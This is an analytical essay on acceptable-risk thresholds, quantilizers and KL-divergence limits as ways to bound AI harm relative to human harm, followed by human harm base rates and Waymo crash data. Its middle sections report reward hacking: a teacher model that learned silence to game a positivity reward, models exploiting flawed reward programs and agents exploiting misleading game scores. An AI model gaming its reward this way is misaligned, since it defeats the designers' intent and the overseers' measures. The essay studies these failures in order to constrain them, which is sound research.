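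Adler accepts that saving time could justify some cut-offs but says that nobody knows which ones. To find out, an agency would have to compare the time a cut-off saves with the mistakes it causes, and doing this properly would require the analyses that the cut-off was meant to avoid. That is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have found the ideal number, but an agency can get a rough answer with less work by fully analysing a small sample of the risks it has ignored and seeing how often it would have acted. Whipple worries instead that a formal cut-off would legitimise risks that agencies now let pass only because they are busy.

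Defenders of fixed limits also hope that setting a number in advance will make special pleading harder. There is some evidence that discretion invites it. Viscusi and Hamilton found that EPA, which could choose its target from a wide range, tended to pick stricter clean-ups where more of the residents voted. It is less clear that a fixed number would have stopped this. Risk, unlike a car's speed, has to be calculated, and Adler sees no good evidence that risk assessments are harder to manipulate than other kinds of analysis. When FDA changed the dose-response curve it used for carcinogens, the allowed dose could fall by a factor of nearly 40 while the limit stayed at one in a million.

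Companies can also lobby over the number itself. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* describes how, in banking, firms that gain from a threshold lobby to keep it and firms that lose from it lobby to move it. One American reporting threshold has stayed the same since 1972, although adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to more than $75,000. A fixed number at least brings the lobbying into the open, because a company that wants a looser limit has to ask for one that also applies to its competitors.

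### Twenty small risks

A more serious problem for cut-offs is that the answer depends on how somebody divides up the danger. Suppose a town faces a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death per person from one large factory. The regulator has a cut-off of one in a million, so the factory fails by a factor of ten. Now suppose the same danger comes from twenty small workshops instead:

1/100,000 ÷ 20 = 1 in 2 million per year from each workshop.

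Each workshop passes easily. The regulator makes twenty correct decisions, yet the residents face the same risk it would have refused to allow from the factory. If a million people were exposed, about ten would die each year, though no workshop would cause more than one death every two years on average.

Whether a risk falls below a fixed cut-off can depend on how risks are counted, even when nobody is cheating, because there is often no natural way to count them. In an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, a house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, made up of a 1 in 20,000 chance for each of two types. With a cut-off of 1 in 15,000, the owner may ignore each type separately but not asbestos in general. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, discuss Smith's solution, which is to ignore outcomes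 that would be abnormal, in the sense of needing a special explanation, instead of outcomes that are improbable. If two outcomes are each abnormal, it is also abnormal for either one to occur, so dividing the risk makes no difference. But the worst outcomes are often the most abnormal. An extreme concentration of radon is more abnormal than a moderate one, and it would be perverse to ignore it for that reason.

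Dividing the people has the same effect as dividing the sources. If each person in 500 towns of 10,000 has a one-in-a-million risk of dying, each town has about a 1% chance of losing somebody, and its council might reasonably decide to ignore that. Across all five million people, the chance of at least one death is over 99%. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a cut-off has to apply to the whole population over time, because otherwise regulators could dismiss a nearly certain death as negligible. But a cut-off applied that way no longer saves any work, because to decide whether one new chemical is negligible, a regulator would have to predict which other chemicals companies will introduce later.

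A regulator can limit the total as well. The Dutch did this when they allowed a risk of 1 in 100,000 from all industrial hazards together, a figure the twenty workshops would just reach. Aircraft designers start with a total and divide it among a hundred possible failures, which works because one manufacturer controls the whole design and can list what might go wrong. No one has that control over all the chemicals a person will meet in a lifetime, or over all the actions of many AI systems run by different companies. A regulator can still guess the number of sources and leave a margin, as the railway engineers did with their 20 technical systems, but it won't soon find out if the guess was too low.

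The engineers Aven and Seif have defended cut-offs as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Both sides have a point, since a cut-off may do little harm when a regulator knows that few risks are being ignored, but may do a lot of harm when the regulator doesn't know this.

### The person and the total

The critics of cut-offs disagree about what should replace them. Adler, in *Against 'Individual Risk'*, wants regulators to consider the danger to the whole exposed population instead of the risk to one particular person. That would address the twenty workshops, if somebody added up their risks, and would end most of the clean-ups that Viscusi and Hamilton studied.

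Hansson thinks that adding up risks and benefits across a population is a mistake. A polluting factory may do Sweden as a whole more good than harm, but its neighbours get all of the pollution and only a small share of the money. Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. This right may be overridden, but normally only when doing so is in the person's own interest. On this view, somebody has to justify exposing a particular person, "Ms Smith", to the risk, not just show that the risk is acceptable in general.

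Both views rule out a number below which a risk can go unquestioned, but they disagree about limits on individual risk. Adler's reasoning implies that such a limit distracts from the total risk to the population. Hansson's implies that a strict ceiling at least stops a government from sacrificing a few people for the convenience of many, though it would not by itself justify the risks below the ceiling. *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment*, which favours cut-offs, recommends considering both individual and population risk. The agencies that Travis and colleagues studied already did roughly that.

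### Baselines are choices too

A limit based on existing harm looks less arbitrary, because somebody has measured the harm. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to derive a standard from such measurements. He assumed that society had already worked out, by trial and error, how much risk it would accept for a given benefit. If so, governments could work out that level of risk from accident statistics and apply it to new technologies such as nuclear power.

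Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for various activities and plotted them against the yearly benefit per person in dollars. He drew three conclusions from the pattern:

- People accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from those imposed on them.
- The risk of death from disease seems to be a yardstick against which people judge other risks.
- The acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so that twice the benefit justifies eight times the risk.

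Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data. The curve for imposed risks rested on only four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards). Natural hazards bring no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. With it removed, the best fit had imposed risk rising with the sixth power of the benefit, and voluntary risk with the power of 1.8. Doubling the benefit would then justify 64 times the imposed risk but only about 3.5 times the voluntary risk. The two curves cross, so the ratio between them isn't constant and the figure of 1,000 has little support.

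The benefits were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much of the economy would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen used the industry's sales instead and got at most about $100. They claimed only that reasonable assumptions could change the estimate that much. Starr had attached warnings to his results, and Otway and Cohen were mainly worried about readers who treated those results as laws of human behaviour.

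Even better data on the risks people bear would not show that they approve of them. Otway and Cohen point out that people act on what they believe about a risk, which may be wrong, while statistics record only what happened. Car travel became more common as it became safer, and Starr took the resulting level of risk as the one society accepts. But incomes were rising at the same time, so perhaps more people could afford cars. Existing harm may also be unjust. Fischhoff's child at the plant gate had no choice about living there. If officials wrongly refuse benefits to disabled applicants twice as often as to others, a limit of "no worse than the officials" would allow a machine to do the same.

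A regulator can use a baseline without making Starr's assumption. Requiring a driverless car to be at least as safe as a careful human driver doesn't imply that anybody consented to the present number of road deaths, only that the new option should be no worse than the one it replaces. This fits Fischhoff's demand for a choice among options better than a fixed number does, as long as the baseline is what would happen otherwise. HSE didn't meet that condition when it looked at miners to set a limit for nuclear workers, because nobody was choosing between a mine and a reactor.

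Baseline-relative limits also work better than fixed limits when a job is divided among several systems. If a company splits a job among twenty AI systems, and each does at most twice the harm that people did at its part, then all twenty together do at most twice the harm that people did at the whole job, however the company divides the work. This fails only if the systems do new work in addition to what people do, since their harm then adds to the harm people already cause.

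Measuring the baseline doesn't remove the arbitrary choices, because somebody still has to pick the fraction or multiple, as the NRC did with its 0.1%. Even with excellent data, a baseline-relative limit needs a separate argument for why that much harm, or any multiple of it, should be allowed. A fixed limit with dubious origins may still be a good convention if the reasons for it leave only a narrow range of acceptable numbers and somebody keeps track of the total risk.

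## Why does a quantilizer's guarantee come out as a multiple of human harm?

The designers of a quantilizer don't know which actions are harmful, or they could forbid them. But they may know roughly how much harm people do on average when choosing actions themselves. Taylor proved that a quantilizer does at most 1/*q* times that much harm on average, where *q* is the fraction of human behaviour it picks from.

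Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to cut its electricity bill. The system takes its base distribution from the actions the hospital's managers might take, and ranks those actions by the money they save. One possible action is to switch off an old refrigerator full of vaccines, but nobody has told the system about the vaccines.

| Action, from largest saving to smallest | Chance that a manager chooses it | Chance that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses it |
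|---|---|---|
| Switch off the refrigerator | 1% | 10% |
| Negotiate a cheaper tariff | 9% | 90% |
| Turn off corridor lights at night | 40% | 0% |
| Do nothing | 50% | 0% |

An AI that maximised savings would switch off the refrigerator every time. The quantilizer picks only from the 10% of managers' actions that save the most, in the same proportions as managers do. It spoils the vaccines 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as the managers but a tenth as often as the maximiser.

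### The proof

Let D(a) be the probability that a person chooses action a. The quantilizer works down the list from the highest-scoring action until the actions it has collected have a total probability of *q* under D. It then chooses each of them with probability

Q(a) = D(a)/*q*

and never chooses anything lower on the list. The last action it collects may take the total past *q*, in which case that action gets only the probability left over. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that the leftover is never more than D(a)/*q*. The quantilizer therefore chooses no action more than 1/*q* times as often as people do.

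Now let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which may be zero but can't be negative. Expected harm is the sum over all the actions:

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/*q*) c(a) = (1/*q*) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The sum on the left is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the last sum is the expected harm of a person doing the same job. The proof's only assumption about c is that it is never negative, so it works for deaths, lost money or any other harm, including kinds nobody has thought of.

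At *q* = 1 the quantilizer imitates people exactly. As *q* shrinks, it comes closer to an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action a person might take, and the limit on harm loosens. For *q* = 0.01, MIRI gives a limit of 100 times the human harm.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best possible rule for a designer who knows only the average harm people do. To see why, we can imagine an opponent who may assign harm to any actions, as long as the average harm people do stays at a fixed amount *h*. The opponent puts all the harm on the action whose probability the AI has raised by the largest factor. If the AI chooses that action *r* times as often as people do, its expected harm is *r* × *h*.

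To guarantee harm of no more than *h*/*q*, then, the AI must not raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/*q*. A quantilizer gets the highest score possible within that cap by raising the best action's probability as far as the cap allows, then the second best's, and so on until it has no probability left to assign.

An agent could instead draw ten actions from the base distribution and take the best one. It would also do at most ten times the human harm, because it can only take an action it has drawn, and drawing ten times makes any particular action at most ten times as likely to come up. But its choices would average about the 91st percentile of human actions, while those of a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would average the 95th.

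Other compromises between imitating people and maximising a score have no useful guarantee. Carey considers agents that always take the action with the highest total of two scores, one for results and one for resembling people. If people choose about equally among a million actions, such an agent takes the top-scoring action a million times as often as they do. If it takes an action that people never take, human behaviour puts no limit on the harm.

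*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building an approximate quantilizer by training a model to imitate people, drawing about 1/*q* actions from it and keeping the best. The essay argues that this is probably not worth the trouble, because a few draws leave the system about as capable as a person, while a large improvement takes many draws and weakens the guarantee. One commenter replies that the fair comparison is with AI systems that don't imitate people, which may have no guarantee at all.

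### Unseen benefits

The proof fails if c can be negative, which happens when a designer counts net harm and lets good effects cancel bad ones. Suppose half of what people do has an unseen benefit of $100 and the other half has an unseen cost of $100. The average is zero, so the bound would be zero. But if the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 picks only from that half and loses $100 every time.

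Carey's version of the guarantee deals with this by assuming that no action has an unseen benefit greater than some amount *C*. If people lose at most *k* on average through unseen effects, the quantilizer's unseen loss is at most

*k*/*q* + *C* × (1 − *q*)/*q*

In the example, *k* is 0, *C* is $100 and *q* is 0.5, which gives the $100. With *q* = 0.1, the second term alone would be $900. If unseen benefits and losses can both be any size, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If losses have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximising, depending on the numbers.

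A regulator can avoid the problem by counting only harm, for example deaths caused without subtracting lives saved. The bound then holds, but the figure for human harm may be large. Surgeons cause some deaths and prevent many more. A quantilizer that ranked operations by a badly chosen score could cause those deaths without saving those lives and still stay within its limit. MIRI lists this among the method's weaknesses, since quantilizers do poorly when ordinary human actions tend to have very good or very bad effects.

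### Turning the multiple into a fixed limit

If a regulator has set a ceiling *B* on expected harm per decision, a designer can work out how selective the quantilizer may be. The guarantee is *h*/*q*, and it must not exceed *B*, so

*q* ≥ *h*/*B*

Suppose people cause one death per million decisions and the ceiling is one per 100,000. Then *q* must be at least 0.1, and the quantilizer may pick from the top tenth of human behaviour. If the ceiling is one per 10 million instead, *q* would have to be at least 10, but it can't be more than 1. Even pure imitation would cause one death per million decisions, ten times the ceiling.

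The nuclear and Dutch industrial limits allow only a small fraction of an existing death rate, but a quantilizer's guarantee can never be lower than the human rate. A regulator who wants AI to be safer than people needs other evidence that it is. The guarantee also depends on *h*, which is hard to estimate for rare harms. If *h* is really twice the designer's estimate, the guaranteed limit is also twice what the designer calculated.

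A quantilizer with a limit of ten times human harm may do less harm than that. With *h* at one in a million and *q* at 0.1, its expected harm could be anywhere from zero to one in 100,000. If harm were unrelated to the ranking, the quantilizer's expected harm would equal the human rate. At the hospital, the quantilizer reaches its limit because the only harmful action is at the top of the list. If the danger had been visitors tripping in dark corridors, the quantilizer would have done no harm, since it never turns off the lights.

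But designers shouldn't count on the favourable case. An action often scores very high because the goal leaves out something that matters, as the hospital's goal left out the vaccines, so the harmful actions may well be concentrated among those with the highest scores.

### Many decisions

The factor of 1/*q* applies to each choice that the quantilizer makes, so the guarantee depends on what counts as one choice. Suppose an AI writes messages one word at a time, and one possible ten-word message would do great damage. If a person writing that message has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing each successive word, they would write the whole message once in 10 billion attempts on average.

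If the AI quantilizes each word separately with *q* = 0.1, it can raise the probability of each word from 1 in 10 to certainty. It may then write the message every time, although each word was a fairly ordinary choice. Over *n* steps the limit becomes

(1/*q*)^*n* × human harm

and for ten steps with *q* = 0.1 the multiple is 10 billion. If the AI instead ranks complete messages and makes a single choice among them, the multiple stays at ten, and it writes the harmful message at most once in a billion attempts. The same applies to any long task. The AI has to choose a whole *policy*, meaning a complete plan for what to do in every situation it might meet, and then stick to it.

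Making a quantilizer safe in this way lowers its performance considerably. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and human scores on each step are spread evenly over that range.

| Method | Average score out of 10 | Largest multiple of human harm |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate people | 5 | 1 |
| Quantilize each step, keeping the top 79% | about 6.0 | about 10 |
| Quantilize whole policies, *q* = 0.1 | about 6.6 | 10 |
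| Quantilize each step, *q* = 0.1 | 9.5 | 10 billion |

Hardly anyone does very well at all ten steps by chance, so the top tenth of whole human performances isn't much better than average. Quantilizing each step more gently, at 0.794, gives almost the same guarantee as quantilizing whole policies at 0.1, because 0.794 to the power of ten is about 0.1. But it scores a little worse, as we would expect from Taylor's optimality result.

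The multiple compounds only when harm depends on a combination of steps. If a quantilizer checked prescriptions, each mistake would affect a different patient, so the harms would simply add up. Over a million checks, it would cause at most 1/*q* times as many deaths as pharmacists doing the same checks. But designers often can't tell in advance whether a new system's harms will combine, and they have far fewer examples of people doing a whole job than of people taking a single step.

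### The limit used in training language models

Companies that train language models commonly use a different limit on how far a system may depart from a base distribution. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn a high score, with a penalty for straying from the original model. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*:

KL = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/D(a))

P(a) is the probability that the new model chooses action a. KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by how often the new model chooses each action. A quantilizer limits the largest ratio, whereas a limit on KL divergence allows one ratio to be very large as long as the others are ordinary.

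The cheapest way to make one event more likely is to raise its probability from *p* to *x* and scale down everything else equally. This costs

*x* ln(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)) nats.

If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution and *x* = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln(95,000), or about 1.09, and the second is about 0.905 × ln(0.905), or −0.09. They add up to 1.00, so a limit of one nat lets the event's probability rise to about 9.5%, which is 95,000 times the original. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.37 is also one nat away from its base distribution, but it can raise the same event's probability to at most 2.7 in a million.

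*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* puts the two limits at opposite ends of one family, the Rényi divergences. Each divergence has an *order*, and those of higher order penalise large ratios more heavily. KL divergence has order 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio has order infinity. The table shows how likely an event can become when each measure is capped at one nat.

| Chance under the base distribution | Limit on KL divergence | Limit on Rényi divergence of order 2 | Limit on the largest ratio |
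|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 4.2% | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.13% | 2.7 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 0.004% | 2.7 in a billion |

Only the last column is a fixed multiple of the human rate. In the KL column, an event that people cause a thousand times less often is only slightly less likely, so human caution gives very little protection.

A KL limit may not usefully restrict expected harm either. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people and has a one-in-a-trillion chance under human control. Raising that chance to 1 in 10,000 adds less than 0.002 nats of KL divergence, but it raises expected deaths from 0.000001 to 100. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for scores. If the scores under the base distribution are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a policy can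 have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. That policy may be no more useful than the original model, because its high score can come entirely from errors in the scoring.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found mostly light ones. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but it is little evidence about harm, since the worst disasters can be far larger than typical accidents.

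Heavy tails cause a different problem for quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues also analysed an agent that picks at random among all the actions above some score, which amounts to a quantilizer. If errors in the score are heavy-tailed and unrelated to an action's true value, the true value of the agent's choices falls back to the ordinary human level as it becomes more selective. The harm bound still holds, but a designer who chose a very small *q* would have accepted a much looser bound with no gain in true value.

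Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. The best policy under such a limit ignores every action below some threshold score. Above the threshold, it multiplies each action's original probability by

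(score − threshold)^(1/(order − 1))

and rescales the results to add up to 1. As the order rises, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the scores above the threshold stop mattering. The policy then picks among the remaining actions in their original proportions, as a quantilizer does. In the language-model experiments of Zhang and colleagues, higher orders kept extreme scores in check better than KL divergence did, and the training score stayed closer to a separate measure of quality. They had made the scores heavy-tailed on purpose in some of these experiments, and in others they let the model exploit weaknesses in the reward program.

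### When the base distribution is only an imitation

In practice the base distribution will usually be a model trained to imitate people, and every bound so far is then a multiple of the harm the imitation would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show how much this can matter. They trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited its KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

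An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks. The trained teacher learned to say nothing, which prompted the student to say nothing back. Switching to silence used up most of the teacher's divergence allowance, but staying silent then added almost no further divergence. Another AI comparing transcripts preferred the original model's to the 10-nat teacher's about 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time. Silence was no less common in longer conversations with the same total allowance. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the total divergence rather than the divergence per word. A limit per word has the same weakness as quantilizing each step, because the allowance grows with every word.

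Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. (A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.) They therefore think the trained model was within 10 nats of the imitation but further than that from human behaviour. They say this happens because a good imitator is uncertain what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to many simple behaviours that no person would choose. Further training can then select for those behaviours.

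A quantilizer has the same weakness. Suppose people would take some action once in a billion decisions, but the imitation gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer may take that action once in 1,000 decisions, a million times as often as people would.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It considers every plausible model of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. The rest of the time, it asks a human for help. With high probability, it never overestimates how likely the person is to take any given action, so a limit set against it is at least as strict as one set against the person. The same reasoning would restore the quantilizer's bound. But the exact method needs an impossible amount of computation, and Cohen and colleagues don't know of a practical approximation.

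### Tests

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simple games, each with a misleading score. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley but earned points for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but earned points for leaning. In the third, a pinball game, a player could get a huge score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned from recordings of human play, 901 games for the car and 380 for pinball.

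Agents trained only to maximise the misleading scores exploited them and did badly at the real tasks. The quantilizers beat these agents in all three games. The most selective quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two games. One likely reason for the weak results is a lack of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is only about four. Carey's theory gave quantilizers a guarantee only in pinball, because cheating there could only lower the true score. The experiments are better evidence about whether quantilizers are useful than about the harm bound, which matters most for events too rare to show up in a few hundred games.

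*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also limits the ratio to a trusted policy, but works backwards from a fixed limit on risk. The user sets that limit, and the method uses records of what a safe policy did to search for the loosest cap on the ratio that keeps the estimated risk under it. A quantilizer's bound covers the worst possible placement of harm, whereas this method uses data on where harm occurred. It can therefore allow a bigger departure from the safe policy if the new policy's most likely actions caused little harm in the records. The safe policy's risk must already be within the user's limit, which is the same condition as *h* being no greater than *B*.

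Prinster and colleagues tried the method on three data sets in which an AI chose which examples to learn from, with a limit of 20% on choices that broke a rule. The method kept violations within the limit, and in some cases the AI learned more accurately than without a limit. They also tested it on an artificial task of designing biological molecules. Without a limit, over 80% of the AI's designs were soon unusable. Limits somewhat above 60% slightly improved the results, probably because the AI wasted fewer attempts.

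Those limits are thousands of times looser than one in 100,000. As a precaution, the method also adds one imaginary record with the worst possible outcome to the real ones, so if all the records count equally, even a safe policy with a perfect history would need about 100,000 recorded decisions to meet a limit of one in 100,000.

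## How well can ordinary human harm be measured?

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the human harm rate. To estimate that rate, a designer or regulator has to decide which people to count, which harm to count, and what to divide the total by (miles, hours, years or single actions). Each of these decisions can change the estimate, even for road deaths, which are among the best-recorded harms.

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). (NHTSA is the US government's road safety agency.) That is 1.10 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. The same deaths give very different rates with other denominators:

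| Denominator | Risk of a death |
|---|---|
| One resident for one year | about 1 in 9,300 |
| One hour of driving | about 1 in 3 million |
| One mile of driving | about 1 in 91 million |
| One second of driving | about 1 in 11 billion |

The figures for an hour and a second assume an average speed of 30 miles per hour. The last row is the closest to a rate per action, because drivers make small decisions all the time. If a regulator allowed an AI driver one death per million decisions, and the AI made one decision a second, it could kill somebody every 280 hours, about 11,000 times as often as human drivers do.

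Even traffic death rates depend on which deaths are counted. NHTSA put the rate for the first half of 2025 at 1.06 per 100 million miles, while the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* implies about 1.16 for the same six months. The council, a safety charity, includes deaths off public roads, such as in driveways, and deaths up to a year after the crash, whereas NHTSA stops counting after 30 days.

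A gap of 9% is small compared with the gaps in other fields. In 2016, Makary and Daniel estimated that medical errors kill about 250,000 Americans a year. In 2020, Rodwin and colleagues estimated that there are about 22,000 preventable deaths a year in US hospitals. A rule that a medical AI must do no more harm than doctors would allow about eleven times as many deaths under the first estimate as under the second.

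### A few people do much of the harm

The choice of comparison group matters most when some groups cause much more harm than others. The FBI estimated about 17,000 murders in the United States in 2024, or 5 for every 100,000 people. About nine in ten known killers are men. An AI agent that matched the average woman would therefore kill at about a fifth of the overall rate, while one that matched the average man would kill at nearly twice the overall rate.

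Falk and colleagues (2014) studied the criminal records of 2.4 million Swedes over three decades. They found that 1% accounted for 63% of all convictions for violent crime, while 96% had no such conviction. Leaving out that 1% lowers the average number of convictions per person by nearly two-thirds. The pattern is similar in medicine, where Studdert and colleagues found that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims between 2005 and 2014.

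Some of this concentration can be due to chance. In any one year, far fewer than one American driver in 1,000 is in a fatal crash, so a tiny minority would account for all the deaths even if everybody drove equally well. The Swedish result is harder to explain by chance, because each person in the worst 1% had at least three convictions.

Alcohol accounts for a large part of the difference in risk between drivers. About 30% of American road deaths in 2023 happened in crashes where a driver was over the usual legal limit. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, leaving them out would reduce the 2025 rate from 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles to about 0.77. The exact figure is unknown because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

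A quantilizer's designer can choose whose behaviour goes into the base distribution. Careful, screened demonstrators should do less harm than average people, which makes the guarantee stricter. But the designer must then measure those demonstrators' harm rate, because the national average would be too high. People may also behave better while being recorded than they ordinarily do at work.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

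Screened demonstrators may do no serious harm at all during the recording. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that their harm rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* per decision, the chance of *N* harmless decisions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The highest rate that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*

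Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. By this rule, a test on 100 rats could miss a cancer risk of nearly 3 in 100.

Now take a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 and a ceiling of one harmful outcome per million decisions. Its guarantee is *h*/*q*, so the human rate *h* can be no higher than

0.01 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million.

By the rule of three, the designer needs about 300 million demonstrations, none of them harmful. If one is harmful, the number rises to about 470 million, and if two are, to about 630 million. If we treat each of Carey's 901 recorded car games as one decision and assume none contained harm, they would support a guarantee of only about 1 in 3.

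Even people who are safe enough will often fail this test. If their true rate of harm is half the permitted rate, they have only a 22% chance of making 300 million decisions without causing harm. If it is a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%. A designer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs either demonstrators far safer than the guarantee requires or many more demonstrations.

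The rule also assumes that the decisions are independent, which is doubtful if a few people do most of the harm. Suppose one person in 5,000 does serious harm once in every 1,000 decisions, and everyone else is harmless. The average rate is then 1 in 5 million, 20 times too high for this quantilizer. If a designer records 300,000 decisions from each of 1,000 people, there is an 82% chance that all of them are harmless. The 300 million recorded decisions would therefore probably contain no serious harm, and the designer would conclude that people are safe enough.

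That conclusion would be right about the 1,000 recruits but wrong about people in general. By the same rule of three, if all 1,000 recruits are harmless, the designer can conclude only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 people are dangerous. To learn more about people in general, the designer needs more recruits as well as more recordings from each.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

American drivers cover 300 million miles in about 47 minutes. Driving is therefore one of the few activities where this much experience is easy to find, though it is much harder to find for a new kind of driver. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety, using the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

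| What the test should show about deaths | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The cars' death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| That cars 20% safer than people really are safer | 11 billion | 500 years |

The figure in the first row again comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the death rate. The last figure is so large because telling two similar death rates apart requires data on many deaths in both groups. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe before sale by test-driving alone.

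A company needs fewer miles to show that its driverless cars are safer than human drivers if it measures something more common than deaths, or if its cars are so much safer that the difference shows up early. Both are true of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares their crashes in five metropolitan areas with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are derived from its published percentages. The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human estimate as exact.

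| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The latest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists, by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. As *Automated vehicles* notes, it found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that hurt a pedestrian, and 82% fewer that hurt a cyclist or motorcyclist. The newer results use the same method.

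Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies a lot with the type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the human total but nearly half of Waymo's. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and even a careful driver can't always avoid being hit from behind.

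*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so it doesn't need to measure mileage. It covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the US government, and its results agree in direction with Waymo's. But the mix shows only which kinds of crashes a company has, not how often it crashes.

### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Most of the difficulty is in estimating how often human drivers crash. Waymo's researchers start with police reports and official estimates of traffic in the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out motorways. They then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crowded city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

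The human and AI figures also have to count the same thing. Waymo counts how many of its cars crash, so the human figure must also count crashed cars rather than crashes, which usually involve two cars. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's figure with the 1.9 would make its cars look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

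Police never hear about many minor crashes, but Waymo must report every crash in which anyone claims an injury. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human figure to allow for this. It then finds that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Even without that correction, the reduction would be 74%. Waymo makes no correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported, so human drivers probably look slightly safer in those comparisons than they are.

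The benchmark also varies by city. In the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo has similar rates in the two cities, 0.67 and 0.56. Its rate is therefore 90% below the human rate in San Francisco but 71% below it in Phoenix, mainly because the human rates differ. Waymo would meet a limit of one-fifth of the human rate in San Francisco but exceed it in Phoenix.

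### Deaths, and what the critics say

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. When the average is three, there is a 5% chance of seeing none, so even a record with no deaths would barely have counted as evidence that Waymo is safer. In January 2025, however, a person died in San Francisco when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo. The Waymo could not reasonably be blamed, but a count that ignores fault has to include the death.

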